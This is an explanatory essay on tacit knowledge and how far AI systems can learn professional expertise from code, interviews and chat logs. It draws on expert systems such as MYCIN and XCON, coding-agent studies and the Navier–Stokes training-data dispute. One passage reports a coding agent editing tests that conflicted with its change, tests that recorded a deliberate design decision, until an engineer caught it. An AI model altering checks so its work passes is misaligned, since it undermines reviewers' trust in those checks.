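| Change history | The limit used to be five. An engineer lowered it one March, with the message "Cut retries after duplicate charges". |
| Team chat | Customers had complained that morning of paying twice. Someone suggested having no retries at all, and others objected that too many good payments would fail. An engineer then wrote, "Spoke to the bank, two is safe." |
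| Engineers' memory only | On the phone, the bank said that it recognises the first three requests as one payment but treats a fourth as new. It planned to fix this, and the team meant to raise the limit afterwards. |

The engineer could have put everything in the last row into words in a minute. In Collins's terms, it is relational knowledge. If the engineer leaves, her colleagues will know that a limit of two is safe, but not why or how long they need to keep it.

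An agent could rediscover part of this without her. If the bank offers a test system, the agent can send the same payment four times and see whether a second charge appears. But no experiment would reveal that the team meant to raise the limit later. Even if nobody remembered the phone call, a reviewer who habitually asks what happens if a payment goes through twice would probably stop the change.

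*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) separates implicit context, which a reader could infer from other records, from tacit context, which nobody has documented. The double charges are implicit context for anyone who can search the chat, because they are recorded there. *PRAXIS* (2026) adds that an agent may see no sign that there is anything to search for. In the payment system, the test is such a sign. Without it, the 2 looks arbitrary and the agent has no reason to search the chat. *PRAXIS* proposes attaching such knowledge to the relevant code and showing it to the agent whenever the agent works on that code.

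### What teams write down

Programmers save their work in commits, which are sets of changes, each with a short message. For *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026), Sun, Saha and colleagues read everything linked to 63 commits from five widely used open-source projects, including code comments, bug reports and reviews. They found the purpose of the change stated for 61 commits and the reason it was needed for 34. They found alternatives that the programmers had considered for only nine, and constraints on the solution for none.

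The reasons for changes are also recorded in different places. For 24 of the 34 commits with a stated need, the need appeared only outside the commit message. In one message, developers announced the end of support for a networking feature called ALPN, but readers had to find the linked bug reports to learn that the feature could crash on Android.

These counts probably overstate how much is missing. The researchers removed the largest changes from the sample, and a small fix may not have had any constraints or alternatives worth mentioning. They also didn't search private chats.

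Sun and colleagues then built a tool that uses a language model to collect the reasons. It found 93% of the relevant sentences that human readers had marked, but about half of the sentences it picked were irrelevant. So a model can gather most of the reasons people wrote down, but the score doesn't cover reasons they never wrote. *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (2026) found a similar limit using commits alone, and predicts that it will persist with better models because it comes from the commits themselves.

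For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed 80. One interviewee said that to find out why someone wrote code a certain way, he has to ask the developer, "but the model has no way to ask". Other teams in the study get around this by setting up their agents to pause and consult a person when they lack something, a practice that about 84% of survey respondents rated effective.

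Better records would also help. *Lore* (2026) proposes using commit messages to record the constraints and rejected alternatives that programmers now leave out. *Rasoi* (2026) suggests that the few people who carry the "big picture" of a codebase in their heads could write their reasons on diagrams of the code.

*The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026), a position paper, argues that engineers do the important deliberation with each other, mostly off the record, before a developer types an instruction to an agent. According to *Mind the Intent Gap* (2026), some of this deliberation has since moved into conversations with personal agents whose memory is private. A record of those conversations may exist, but the engineer's colleagues can't read it.

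### What agents can rebuild

The reply to Naur is that a newcomer can rebuild much of a program's theory by reading the code, running the tests and asking questions, all of which agents now do. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) goes further, arguing that well-written natural language can convey the theory itself. Experiments are also easier to run on software than on Collins's lasers. An agent can delete a puzzling line, see which tests fail and put the line back, and can repeat this hundreds of times.

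The largest body of evidence here comes from Microsoft (2026), which used a coding agent for ten months on dotnet/runtime, about 14 million lines of code at the base of its .NET software. By March 2026 the agent had opened 878 pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers review before merging. The maintainers had merged 535 and closed 253 without merging, a success rate of 68%, compared with 87% for Microsoft's own staff. However, the staff gave the agent more limited tasks and kept the harder ones. Programmers later reversed three of the agent's merged changes, about the same rate as for everyone else's changes.

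One case is very similar to that of the retry limit. An engineer asked the agent to make the software reject some odd search patterns that it had been accepting. The agent made the change neatly and altered the tests that conflicted with it. The engineer read those alterations, realised that earlier programmers had written the tests to record a deliberate decision, and dropped the change. This case supports both sides, because the decision was there in the text, as the reply says it would be, but the engineer, not the agent, recognised it.

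On the same day, the agent found a bug that would have taken the engineer hours or perhaps a day to find, because the engineer didn't know that code well. The agent failed at another task after more than 20 commits. According to Microsoft, it failed because it lacked architectural judgement, which comes from long familiarity with a codebase's conventions and history.

At Microsoft, a coding agent succeeded more often in a set of compilers with decades of history (75%) than in Aspire, a project that began in 2023 (65%). This is only weak evidence that lost history isn't the main obstacle for agents, because the teams chose different tasks. Naur could answer that the old projects are still alive in his sense, since people who know them picked the tasks and reviewed every change. The agent's success rate rose from 42% in the first month to about 71%, which Microsoft attributes to staff learning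 which tasks to give it and how to write the instructions.

A change to a program can pass the automated tests and still not fit the project's design. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three mature projects review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human changes that their projects had already merged. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge. Some didn't work properly, and others broke the project's standards. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do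 better.

Research on whether agents damage a program's structure over time has had mixed results. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents' code deteriorated faster than people's in long tasks with many rounds of changes. But another study found no change in the number of structural flaws after Java projects adopted agents, and in a third, giving a model a document about the architecture made its code fit the intended design better. Naur's group B also had such documents, but they weren't enough to preserve the program's structure.

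These studies support Naur's observations that records leave out many of the reasons behind a program and that a change can work but be wrong for the design. They don't support his claim that nobody could revive a program from its records, because none of them tested it. A fair test would give an agent an abandoned program with all its records, ask for several years' worth of changes, and have the original programmers judge the results.

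Even while the team is still employed, agents may also create the situation Naur feared. Lyu and colleagues describe "comprehension debt", which builds up when developers accept code before they can explain it. One interviewee said that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines and can now be 10,000 or 20,000, and that people have started to give up reading them. Some teams let AI maintain the code they don't understand. Others would keep only the specifications, tests and supporting tools and have an agent write the program again when they need it, which is close to Naur's advice to discard a dead program and start afresh. In the payment system, the limit of two retries would survive the rewrite as long as its test did, but the new program would keep the limit even if the bank had fixed the fault that made it necessary years ago.

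## Turning experts' explanations into rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers made the first large attempt to automate professional knowledge. They asked experts to explain what they knew, and built expert systems, programs that store this knowledge as explicit rules and apply them to new cases. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, called the person who builds such a program a "knowledge engineer" and listed acquiring the experts' knowledge among the important problems. If experts can't say most of what they know, these programs should have been poor at experts' jobs.

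Weitz (1990), in *Managing Expert Systems*, describes the usual procedure as a long series of interviews, with a working prototype from early on. Suppose a knowledge engineer interviews the accountant about reconciliation. She says that late payments are usually just timing differences, so the engineer writes a rule:

IF a payment is in the books AND it is not on the bank statement AND it is no more than five days old, THEN carry it forward to next month.

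The engineer runs the program on last month's accounts and shows her the results. She sees that it has carried forward a cheque that the firm had cancelled, and points out that a cancelled cheque will never clear. The engineer adds a rule about cancelled cheques and runs another month, and they repeat this until she finds few mistakes. She hadn't thought of cancelled cheques in the interview, but she recognises the error immediately.

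### MYCIN and the meningitis test

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford began in 1972, advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to give. In English, one of its rules runs roughly as follows:

IF the infection is a primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood with no other known site of infection) AND the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body AND the bacteria probably entered through the gut, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that they are *Bacteroides*.

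MYCIN worked backwards from the question. To identify the bacteria, it looked for rules that could name them, then checked each rule's conditions, using other rules or asking the doctor. When the conditions held, the rule "fired", meaning that the program added its conclusion to what it knew about the patient. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, an expert's estimate of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. If the doctor is sure of the first two conditions but puts the third at 0.8, MYCIN multiplies 0.7 by the weakest condition:

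0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

If another rule supports *Bacteroides* at 0.4, the two combine to give

0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.74

so extra evidence always helps but never takes the total past 1.

The best test of the program is *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A doctor who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed drugs from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

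| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five Stanford specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident (a doctor in training) | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
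| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. The differences across all ten prescribers were statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists in particular. A fair reading is that it matched them. The judges also disagreed a lot. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone, which the other four judges rejected because they would have added a second drug.

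The test left out part of a doctor's skill, because somebody had already examined the patients and written down what mattered. MYCIN's knowledge also didn't come only from interviews, since its builders supplemented the specialists' experience with published case series and hundreds of patient records. Still, a program made largely of stated rules did as well as specialists on hard cases, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the important part of such expertise can't be put into words.

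Even so, MYCIN never entered routine use. In 1976 Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues described it as a research system that needed further evaluation before doctors could rely on it in a clinic. After the meningitis test, Yu and colleagues still listed open questions, including whether doctors would accept it, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what the legal implications were. Using it could also take half an hour, because hospitals kept their records on paper and a doctor had to type in answers at a terminal. These are good reasons for a hospital not to buy the program, but they aren't evidence that its rules were missing anything.

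### XCON at Digital

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose from so many options that most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. For each order, staff had to check that no necessary part was missing and work out how roughly 90 components fitted together. Digital had tried several times to write a conventional program for this and failed. John McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) tells how he and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built an expert system for the job, first called R1 and later XCON.

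McDermott wrote the first version, which had about 250 rules, after a few days of instruction from a Digital engineer, with the help of two manuals and some telephone calls. It could configure simple orders, and he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. He then spent five months showing its output to experts and discussing the mistakes they found. One mistake often led to several new rules, because it reminded the expert of related problems. By September 1979 there were about 750 rules, of which only a third had been in the first version and the rest handled special cases.

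Digital then had six experts check the program's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, 10 of them in finer details than the company's own staff normally worked out. Results in the factories were worse. From May to December 1980, staff reported problems with about 40% of orders. Only about two-fifths of those reports, covering roughly 16% of orders, came from wrong or missing rules. The rest were false alarms or came from errors in the parts database or in the orders as typed in.

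XCON became the standard example of a commercially successful expert system. *Time* reported in *Putting Knowledge to Work* that it configured almost every Digital computer. Middlesex University's teaching notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, say that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year. Notes from the University of Auckland give Digital's own figure as about $40 million a year, after many millions in development costs. Neither set of notes shows how the savings were calculated.

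After seven years XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or some 60 a week. By 1980, Digital had already set up a team of 12 to look after the program. In the late 1980s XCON still did its job satisfactorily, but it had become so hard to modify that Digital was rewriting it in a new programming language designed to make maintenance easier.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

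Getting knowledge out of experts and into a program was slow work, and researchers called this the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Weitz, who calls it the "knowledge engineering bottleneck", says a large system typically took years of labour to get from prototype to use. The bottleneck had several causes, most of which have little to do with tacit knowledge, though people sometimes cite it as proof that expertise is tacit.

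The one cause that concerns tacit knowledge is that experts left things out. McDermott concluded that they apparently noticed what was missing only when they saw the program make a mistake. For two parts of the task, the experts "swore (falsely, it turned out)" that they had told him everything relevant. But he also reports that once an expert had found a mistake, their discussion always produced a description of when the program's action was wrong and what it should have done instead. The knowledge was tacit in the weak sense that the experts hadn't stated it but could when a case prompted them.

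This evidence comes from a field well suited to rules, since whether a circuit board fits in a slot is much more definite than whether a client is being evasive. Weitz advises managers to choose narrow, well-defined tasks for expert systems and to avoid problems that need common sense, so the published successes probably under-represent the work that experts find hardest to explain.

Another cause was that rules affected each other. Suppose the accountant adds that any missing payment over £10,000 needs a telephone call to the bank. A two-day-old payment of £15,000 now satisfies both this rule and the rule for carrying payments forward, and the engineer has to decide which takes priority or whether both apply. XCON's rule language generally gave priority to the rule that matched more details of the situation, and McDermott found it easy to add rules in the early years. Adding them gets harder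 as their number grows. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, describe how difficult it was to know what else a new rule would affect. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, blame builders for rarely specifying what each rule was for. Interactions between rules would be a problem even if the experts had explained everything perfectly, as interactions between parts are in any large program.

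The work also kept changing. Digital brought out new components, and each one could make old rules wrong. In medicine, one of the ten meningitis cases called for a drug combination that had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. Knowledge that goes out of date may still be easy to write down, but someone has to keep updating it.

Sometimes the builders hadn't asked the right person. About 20% of orders were incomplete, and XCON added the missing parts. In July 1980 a manager at the factory explained that this made the output useless for assembly, because the factory built what it could from the original order while it asked the customer about the rest. This shocked McDermott, since adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building the program. Like the clinic receptionist, the manager had learned this on the job and could explain it in a minute.

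Experts may also be reluctant to help, or hard to reach. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed AI developers at a large fashion company for four years and compared two projects by the same team. The developers got the expertise they needed in one project but not in the other. They did better where responsibility for the task was clear, where the task was central to the experts' jobs, and where the experts all did it in much the same way. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that experts sometimes withhold or obscure what they know for fear of losing their jobs. It can be hard for developers to tell whether an expert is unwilling to explain something or unable to.

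### Asking experts better questions

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for drawing out what experts leave unsaid. In some, an interviewer asks about a particular difficult case rather than for general rules. She establishes the sequence of events, then goes back over each decision to ask what the expert noticed, what else he considered and what a beginner would have got wrong. In others, the expert thinks aloud while working.

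In the early 1990s, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used this kind of interview with nurses in neonatal intensive care. The nurses could often tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before laboratory tests showed it, and they tended to attribute this to intuition. But when they went back over particular babies, they could describe specific signs, many of which were missing from the medical literature of the time.

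Other studies measured how much experts leave out when they describe their work unaided. Richard Clark, an educational psychologist at the University of Southern California, and his colleagues asked trauma surgeons to describe an operation from memory, and compared the descriptions with a fuller account based on cognitive task analysis. The surgeons had left out about 70% of the steps and decisions. The true gap might be larger, because the fuller account also came from what surgeons said, and anything that no surgeon could put into words would be missing from both. It might also be smaller, because a surgeon who performs the operation slightly differently would seem to have left out steps that he never takes.

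A more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more accurate. An expert pressed for reasons may give a sensible one that played no part in the decision. Researchers can check this by comparing what experts say with what they do. They have done this with tutors, comparing the rules the tutors stated with rules inferred from their replies.

### Language models as interviewers

A language model can keep asking questions for as long as people will answer them, so researchers have started to use models as knowledge engineers. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that interviews employees to find out what a table of company data means. The agent starts with only the table's name, its column names and a chart of who reports to whom. It questions junior staff first, and if someone mentions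 a colleague who might know more, it goes to that colleague next. After each answer, it rewrites its description of the table, scores the description out of ten, lists the gaps and decides whom to ask next.

The agent acquired complete knowledge of the table in 94.9% of 864 simulations. It could succeed without reaching the one specialist who had originally known everything, because pieces of the information had spread to other employees. But the employees were also language models, and the researchers had given them facts about the columns in words, so everything the agent recovered was what Collins calls relational knowledge. The result shows that an agent can find scattered facts and combine them, which would have helped with XCON's incomplete orders. It doesn't show that an agent could do what Crandall and Getchell-Reiter did with the nurses, or that employees would share what they know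 if doing so might put their jobs at risk.

Models may already be more useful after the interview, when the expert's explanations have to be turned into rules. In a recent project at a small specialty shop, customers had to make a series of choices that depended on each other, and the owner had learned over many years how to guide them. A developer interviewed the owner in person, then used a language model to turn the notes into draft rules for review and to help write the program. The finished tool is a conventional program with fixed rules, like a very small XCON, but one developer did work that would once have needed a knowledge engineer as well as programmers. If this works elsewhere, it will mostly reduce the work of writing and revising rules, which was a large part of Digital's trouble with XCON. The project is only an anecdote, though, and doesn't show how faithfully the rules reproduce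 the owner's judgement. A good test, modelled on the 1979 evaluation of MYCIN, would give the program and several experienced salespeople the same new cases and have outside experts judge the answers without knowing whose they were.

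## What a chat history records and what it leaves out

Interviews take up experts' time, and the interviewer has to think of the right questions. A chat history takes the expert almost no extra time, because she writes it while doing her job. But she writes only what the other party needs to help her, which may be much less than someone learning the job would need.

### A payment in two parts

Suppose the accountant runs her reconciliation script at the end of another month. It flags a payment of £4,180 to a supplier that is in the books but not on the bank statement. She looks at the statement and finds two payments to that supplier on the same day, of £2,500 and £1,680. She checks the bank's website and sees that the clerk who pays the bills can send at most £2,500 at a time, so he must have split this payment.

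The auditors like one entry per invoice, so she doesn't want to enter it in the books as two payments. She doesn't want to match such payments by hand either, because there will be more of them. So she tells the AI system to match one entry to several bank payments if the supplier and date are the same and the total agrees to the penny. The system asks whether the parts might go out on different days, and she says no. It changes the script, the new version works, and she thanks the system. A month later the clerk sends one part on a Friday and the other on the Monday, and the script reports the payment as missing. She is in a hurry, so she matches it by hand and never mentions the problem.

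The chat leaves out at least four things:

- What she saw elsewhere. The £2,500 limit was on the bank's website, so a reader of the chat can't tell why the payments are split, or that raising the clerk's limit would end the problem.
- The options she rejected. She dismissed two of them in her head within a few seconds.
- Her reasons. She asked for agreement to the penny, presumably so that the script wouldn't pair unrelated payments, but she wrote down only the demand.
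- Whether the result held up. The last message is a thank-you. A developer who takes thanks as a sign of success would be training a model on a rule that failed a month later.

Other records can supply some of what the chat leaves out, though none includes the two rejected options. The next month's books would show that she matched a payment by hand, much as SWE-chat links each session to the code the programmer kept.

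### Corrections, questions and standards

The chat also contains things missing from the finished script and the books. The most useful are probably the corrections, because each one pairs a wrong answer with an expert's explanation of the error. McDermott spent five months showing XCON's output to experts to get corrections like these, whereas the accountant produces them as part of her normal work.

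Follow-up questions bring out details that the expert hadn't thought to mention. She answered the question about different days clearly, but her answer turned out to be wrong, so a chat is better evidence of what an expert believes than of what is true. Her own questions are informative too. If she asks whether the script handles refunds, a model could learn that refunds are worth checking.

People also state their standards when they chat with AI systems. An accountant might spell out that totals have to agree to the penny because the system has no information about the firm, whereas a colleague in her office would already know. Chat histories may therefore contain standards that people rarely mention to each other. An agent's log also shows which decisions the user made and which the agent made.

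The absence of a correction is much harder to interpret. The expert may have approved of the answer, missed a mistake, or fixed it herself without saying so.

### Who writes the messages

How much expertise a company's chats contain also depends on who writes them. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI, examined how organisations used ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, six months after adopting it. The sample had 17,446,551 messages from 1,764 organisations. Software matched the messages to the senders' job titles and sorted about half of them by task, without researchers reading individual messages.

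Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same organisation, while managers, directors and executives sent fewer. Seniority isn't the same as expertise, and many users had no usable job title, but the pattern suggests that beginners write a disproportionate share of these logs. When a trainee asks how to treat a late payment, the expertise in the chat comes mostly from the model, so training on that chat would capture little of what the firm's experts know.

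The work was varied. More than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half did technical digital work. People in finance and accounting made up about 5% of weekly users at the average organisation. These figures show what people used ChatGPT for, but not whether the results were right or whether people kept them. Chatterji and colleagues warn against treating the number of messages as a full measure of economic importance.

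### A flag outside the chat

Missing information can limit what a model learns, however much data of the same kind is added. Suppose customers of an online shop keep sending the identical complaint, "My refund hasn't arrived." An expert support worker checks a flag in the customer's account that shows whether they have confirmed their bank details. She tells the customer to wait two more days if the flag is set, and asks them to confirm their details if it isn't. The flag is set in 70% of cases, and she never mentions it in the chat.

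A model trained on these chats sees identical complaints followed by two different replies. If it answers "wait" with probability p, the share of cases in which it matches the expert is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is highest when p = 1, so the best the model can do is to tell everyone to wait, which matches her 70% of the time. If it instead copies her proportions and says "wait" in a random 70% of cases, it matches her only 58% of the time. Ten million chats would give it a more precise estimate of the 70%, but they wouldn't tell it which customers are in the other 30%. The limit also shows up in the training loss. On this choice, the average loss can't fall below

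−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

Access to the account removes the limit, as long as the model can read the flag when it answers and can learn that the flag matters. The developer could tell it so, or could attach the account data to past chats and let the model find the pattern. This wouldn't take many chats, because an unrelated yes/no field that is set on half of all accounts would agree with all of her replies in 20 chats only about once in a million times. A few dozen chats with the account data attached would therefore help the model more here than ten million without it.

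But the 70% limit applies to matching the expert's replies, not to helping customers. A model without access could write, "If you have confirmed your bank details, please wait two more days. If not, please confirm them now." This wouldn't match either of her replies, but it would give every customer the right instructions.

### The data-processing inequality

A theorem in information theory, the mathematical study of communication, states a more general limit. Let K be the expert's private knowledge, L the log of her work, and M a model trained only on that log. Then

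I(K;M) ≤ I(K;L)

Here I(K;L) is the mutual information between K and L, which is the average amount that seeing the log reduces uncertainty about what the expert knows. It is measured in bits, each of which halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The theorem, called the data-processing inequality, means that the model can't contain more information about the expert's private knowledge than the log does.

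For example, suppose an accountant queries every payment that is more than a certain number of days late. To an outsider, her limit is equally likely to be any whole number from one to eight, which is three bits of uncertainty. The log shows her decisions on payments that were three, five and seven days late. Whatever her limit is, those decisions narrow it down to two neighbouring numbers. If she let the first two pass and queried the third, it must be five or six. The log has supplied two of the three bits. The model can't get the last bit from the log, so it can't determine whether she would query a payment that is six days late.

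Using a larger model, going through the log more often, having another model summarise it, or generating thousands of practice examples from it wouldn't supply the missing information, because these methods only process the log. Asking the accountant about a six-day delay would add new information.

The inequality limits how much of this accountant's expertise a model can recover, but not whether it can reproduce that expertise by doing the job as well as she does. A model trained on old payments with known outcomes might find that six days is the best point to start asking questions. That limit might even be better than the accountant's, but the model would still not have recovered hers. If the model also learns from textbooks, the theorem applies to the log and the textbooks together. K therefore has to be private knowledge, since anything she learned from a textbook is available to the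 model as well.

The inequality limits performance too when the only standard is one person's judgement, such as what a senior partner considers reasonable.

### What people keep out of workplace chat

The theorem doesn't establish how much information a real log contains. The Slack study by Watanabe and Ishimaru gives some idea, though its test was narrow. The models read the messages in pieces, listed skills and technical terms for each person, and marked each as known, maybe known or unknown. The 27 participants then rated themselves on those terms from 0 to 100 without seeing the models' marks.

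The average error ranged from 21 points for the best model to 33 for the worst. If people's ratings were spread evenly over the scale, guessing 50 every time would give an average error of 25. By that standard, the best model was only slightly better than guessing, and five of the seven were worse. Watanabe and Ishimaru are more positive, concluding that models can estimate people's knowledge meaningfully but can't yet do so reliably in detail.

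People rated only the terms that the models had found in the chats, so the study couldn't measure what the chats left out altogether. For example, if an engineer was an excellent negotiator but negotiation never came up on Slack, nobody would have asked her about it.

Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that longer histories helped so little because many messages are acknowledgements, social talk or arrangements, and because people may rarely put some of their knowledge into chat. Adding more messages such as "thanks" or "see you at three" would barely increase I(K;L).

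Lee and colleagues found some of the reasons people keep things out of chat. For their CHOIR study, they ran a chatbot for a month in the Slack workspaces of four university labs, including their own. It answered questions from the lab's documents, and when a Slack discussion produced something worth keeping, it could draft an addition for the lab's director to approve. The 21 participants asked 107 questions. The chatbot could answer only 45, partly because the labs had written so little down. Two labs had no documents at the start, so the researchers compiled some from lab websites and graduate handbooks. The directors updated the documents 38 times during the month.

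Students asked 95 of the questions but passed on only 11 to other people, more than half of them anonymously. In three of the labs, they mostly asked by private message, and one student said he was afraid of asking "dumb questions". Two directors wondered whether anyone was using the chatbot. In the fourth lab, where the students knew each other well, they asked 21 questions in public and five in private, and their director updated the documents more often than any other director. A company that collected only its public channels would therefore learn more from a team whose members trust each other than from an equally expert team whose members don't.

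Some knowledge never reached the chat because students often went straight to the person they thought would know, and several professors preferred to give certain advice face to face. If a student asks how many hours a week to work, a stored answer of "40" would miss what one of these professors considered the important thing, which is finding out why the student is asking.

### Recording screens and keystrokes

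An employer who wants a fuller record can capture what people do on their computers as well as their messages. A recording of the accountant's screen could supply two of the four things missing from her chat. It would show her comparing the two payments on the statement and opening the bank's website, where the £2,500 limit appears. It would also show her matching a payment by hand a month later, so a developer would learn that the same-day rule had failed.

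It would reveal less about the options she rejected and her reasons. If she had started typing an instruction and deleted it, a keystroke log would include the deleted words. But she rejected both options without touching the keyboard, and no recording would show that she was thinking of the auditors.

The refund example shows that the kind of recording matters. A screen recording captures the flag, along with everything else on the account page the support worker sees. A keystroke log might show that she switched windows before replying, but not the flag itself. A model trained on keystrokes and chats would learn that she checks something, but it would still match her at most 70% of the time.

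Employers can also try to get more of the work into text. According to The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026), staff are under growing pressure to communicate in ways that let AI systems collect what they say. This might capture reasons that a screen recording would miss, if people write them down honestly. But workers who object to being recorded can talk offline, and the students who asked for anonymity show that people are careful about what they put in writing even when the stakes are low.

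### What AI companies may do with chats

Whether an AI company can train on these chats depends partly on the kind of account. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts for ChatGPT and for Codex, its coding tool, unless the user opts out. By default, it doesn't train on content from its business products or its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. So if the accountant works through her personal account and hasn't opted out, her corrections may end up in training data, whatever her employer has agreed with OpenAI.

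Excluding chats from training doesn't rule out other uses. In *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore*, Chavez (2026) says that OpenAI's contract with business customers allows it to use de-identified, aggregated versions of their data to improve its products and add features. Chavez is an investor who also runs a company selling privacy and consent software, so he benefits if businesses worry about this. As an example, he cites OpenAI's study of 1,764 organisations and says its 17 million messages were matched against the companies' financial results, but Chatterji and colleagues used a separate sample of public companies for the financial analysis. His distinction between a model learning from chats and a company learning from them is still fair. But OpenAI would learn very little from counts of messages by task and job title about how an accountant decides which payments to query.

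People may also read the chats. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, the journalist Joseph Cox (2026) reports from leaked documents that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises several ChatGPT replies. Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI filters the conversations to remove personal information, but it acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. Some tasks also come with a summary of the user's past requests, which can include where they live. Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review too.

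Human review adds the reviewer's opinion of the replies, which wasn't in the log. How much this helps with professional work depends on the reviewer. Anyone can tell whether a reply to the accountant is clear and polite, but a contractor who has never reconciled an account may not notice that the same-day rule will fail when a payment is split over a weekend.

### Buckmaster's prompts and Navier–Stokes

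In September 2026, a dispute in mathematics showed how hard it can be to tell whether a company has learned from someone's chats. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved several closely related problems with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved the equations can break down.

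Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a statement published by Buckmaster, who said that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked OpenAI staff whether the model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. By his account, they replied that it didn't look things up in users' data, but nobody answered when he repeated the question about training. He added that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and wasn't accusing anyone.

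OpenAI's position became firmer over the next two days. In its announcement, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before it was public and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it could not rule out, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. On 9 September, according to Smithsonian Magazine, it told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. The pair had worked on the problem for most of a year, so this did not rule out influence from earlier prompts. Chavez reports that on 10 September the company cited an internal review and ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, even through training.

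Comparing the proofs doesn't settle whether OpenAI's system drew on Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the one they had been using. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that their work had influenced the proof, and said the system had solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, by totally different means. The similarity is weak evidence of copying because, according to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster gives those two much of the credit for his own results.

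Some information about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work reached OpenAI as a rumour. The company says it started its effort on 1 September after hearing that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and realised only later that the rumour was about them. Chavez argues that knowing what someone is working on is almost as valuable as knowing what they find. That seems too strong here, since OpenAI says it set its agents to work on every version of all the open Millennium problems. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof, 88 hours after the effort began, had about 10,000 agents working at once.

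OpenAI may have recovered some of the two mathematicians' expertise by training the system partly on the drafts, or it may have reproduced that expertise from published work and a great deal of computation. Either could have led to the same proof, so someone outside the company would have to examine its training records to find out which happened.

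## Learning expert skill from recorded conversations

Outsiders can't tell what, if anything, OpenAI's system learned from Buckmaster's drafts. For some other systems, researchers know which conversations the model learned from and have measured how well people or models performed using what it learned. The two most direct tests concern customer support workers and mathematics tutors. Both tests rely on a model finding patterns in what experts did, so it helps to know how developers train a model to copy an expert and how copying can go wrong.

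### Copying the expert's next move

For imitation learning, a record of work is a list of situations and what the expert did in each. In a support chat, the situation is the conversation so far, and the action is the worker's next message. In an agent's log, the action might be a command or a change to a file. The developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible:

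maximise the sum of ln π(a | s) over all recorded steps

Here π(a | s) is the probability the model gives the expert's action a in situation s. Suppose an expert sent three replies in a chat, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the model producing all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so training on single replies also makes the expert's whole side of the chat more probable.

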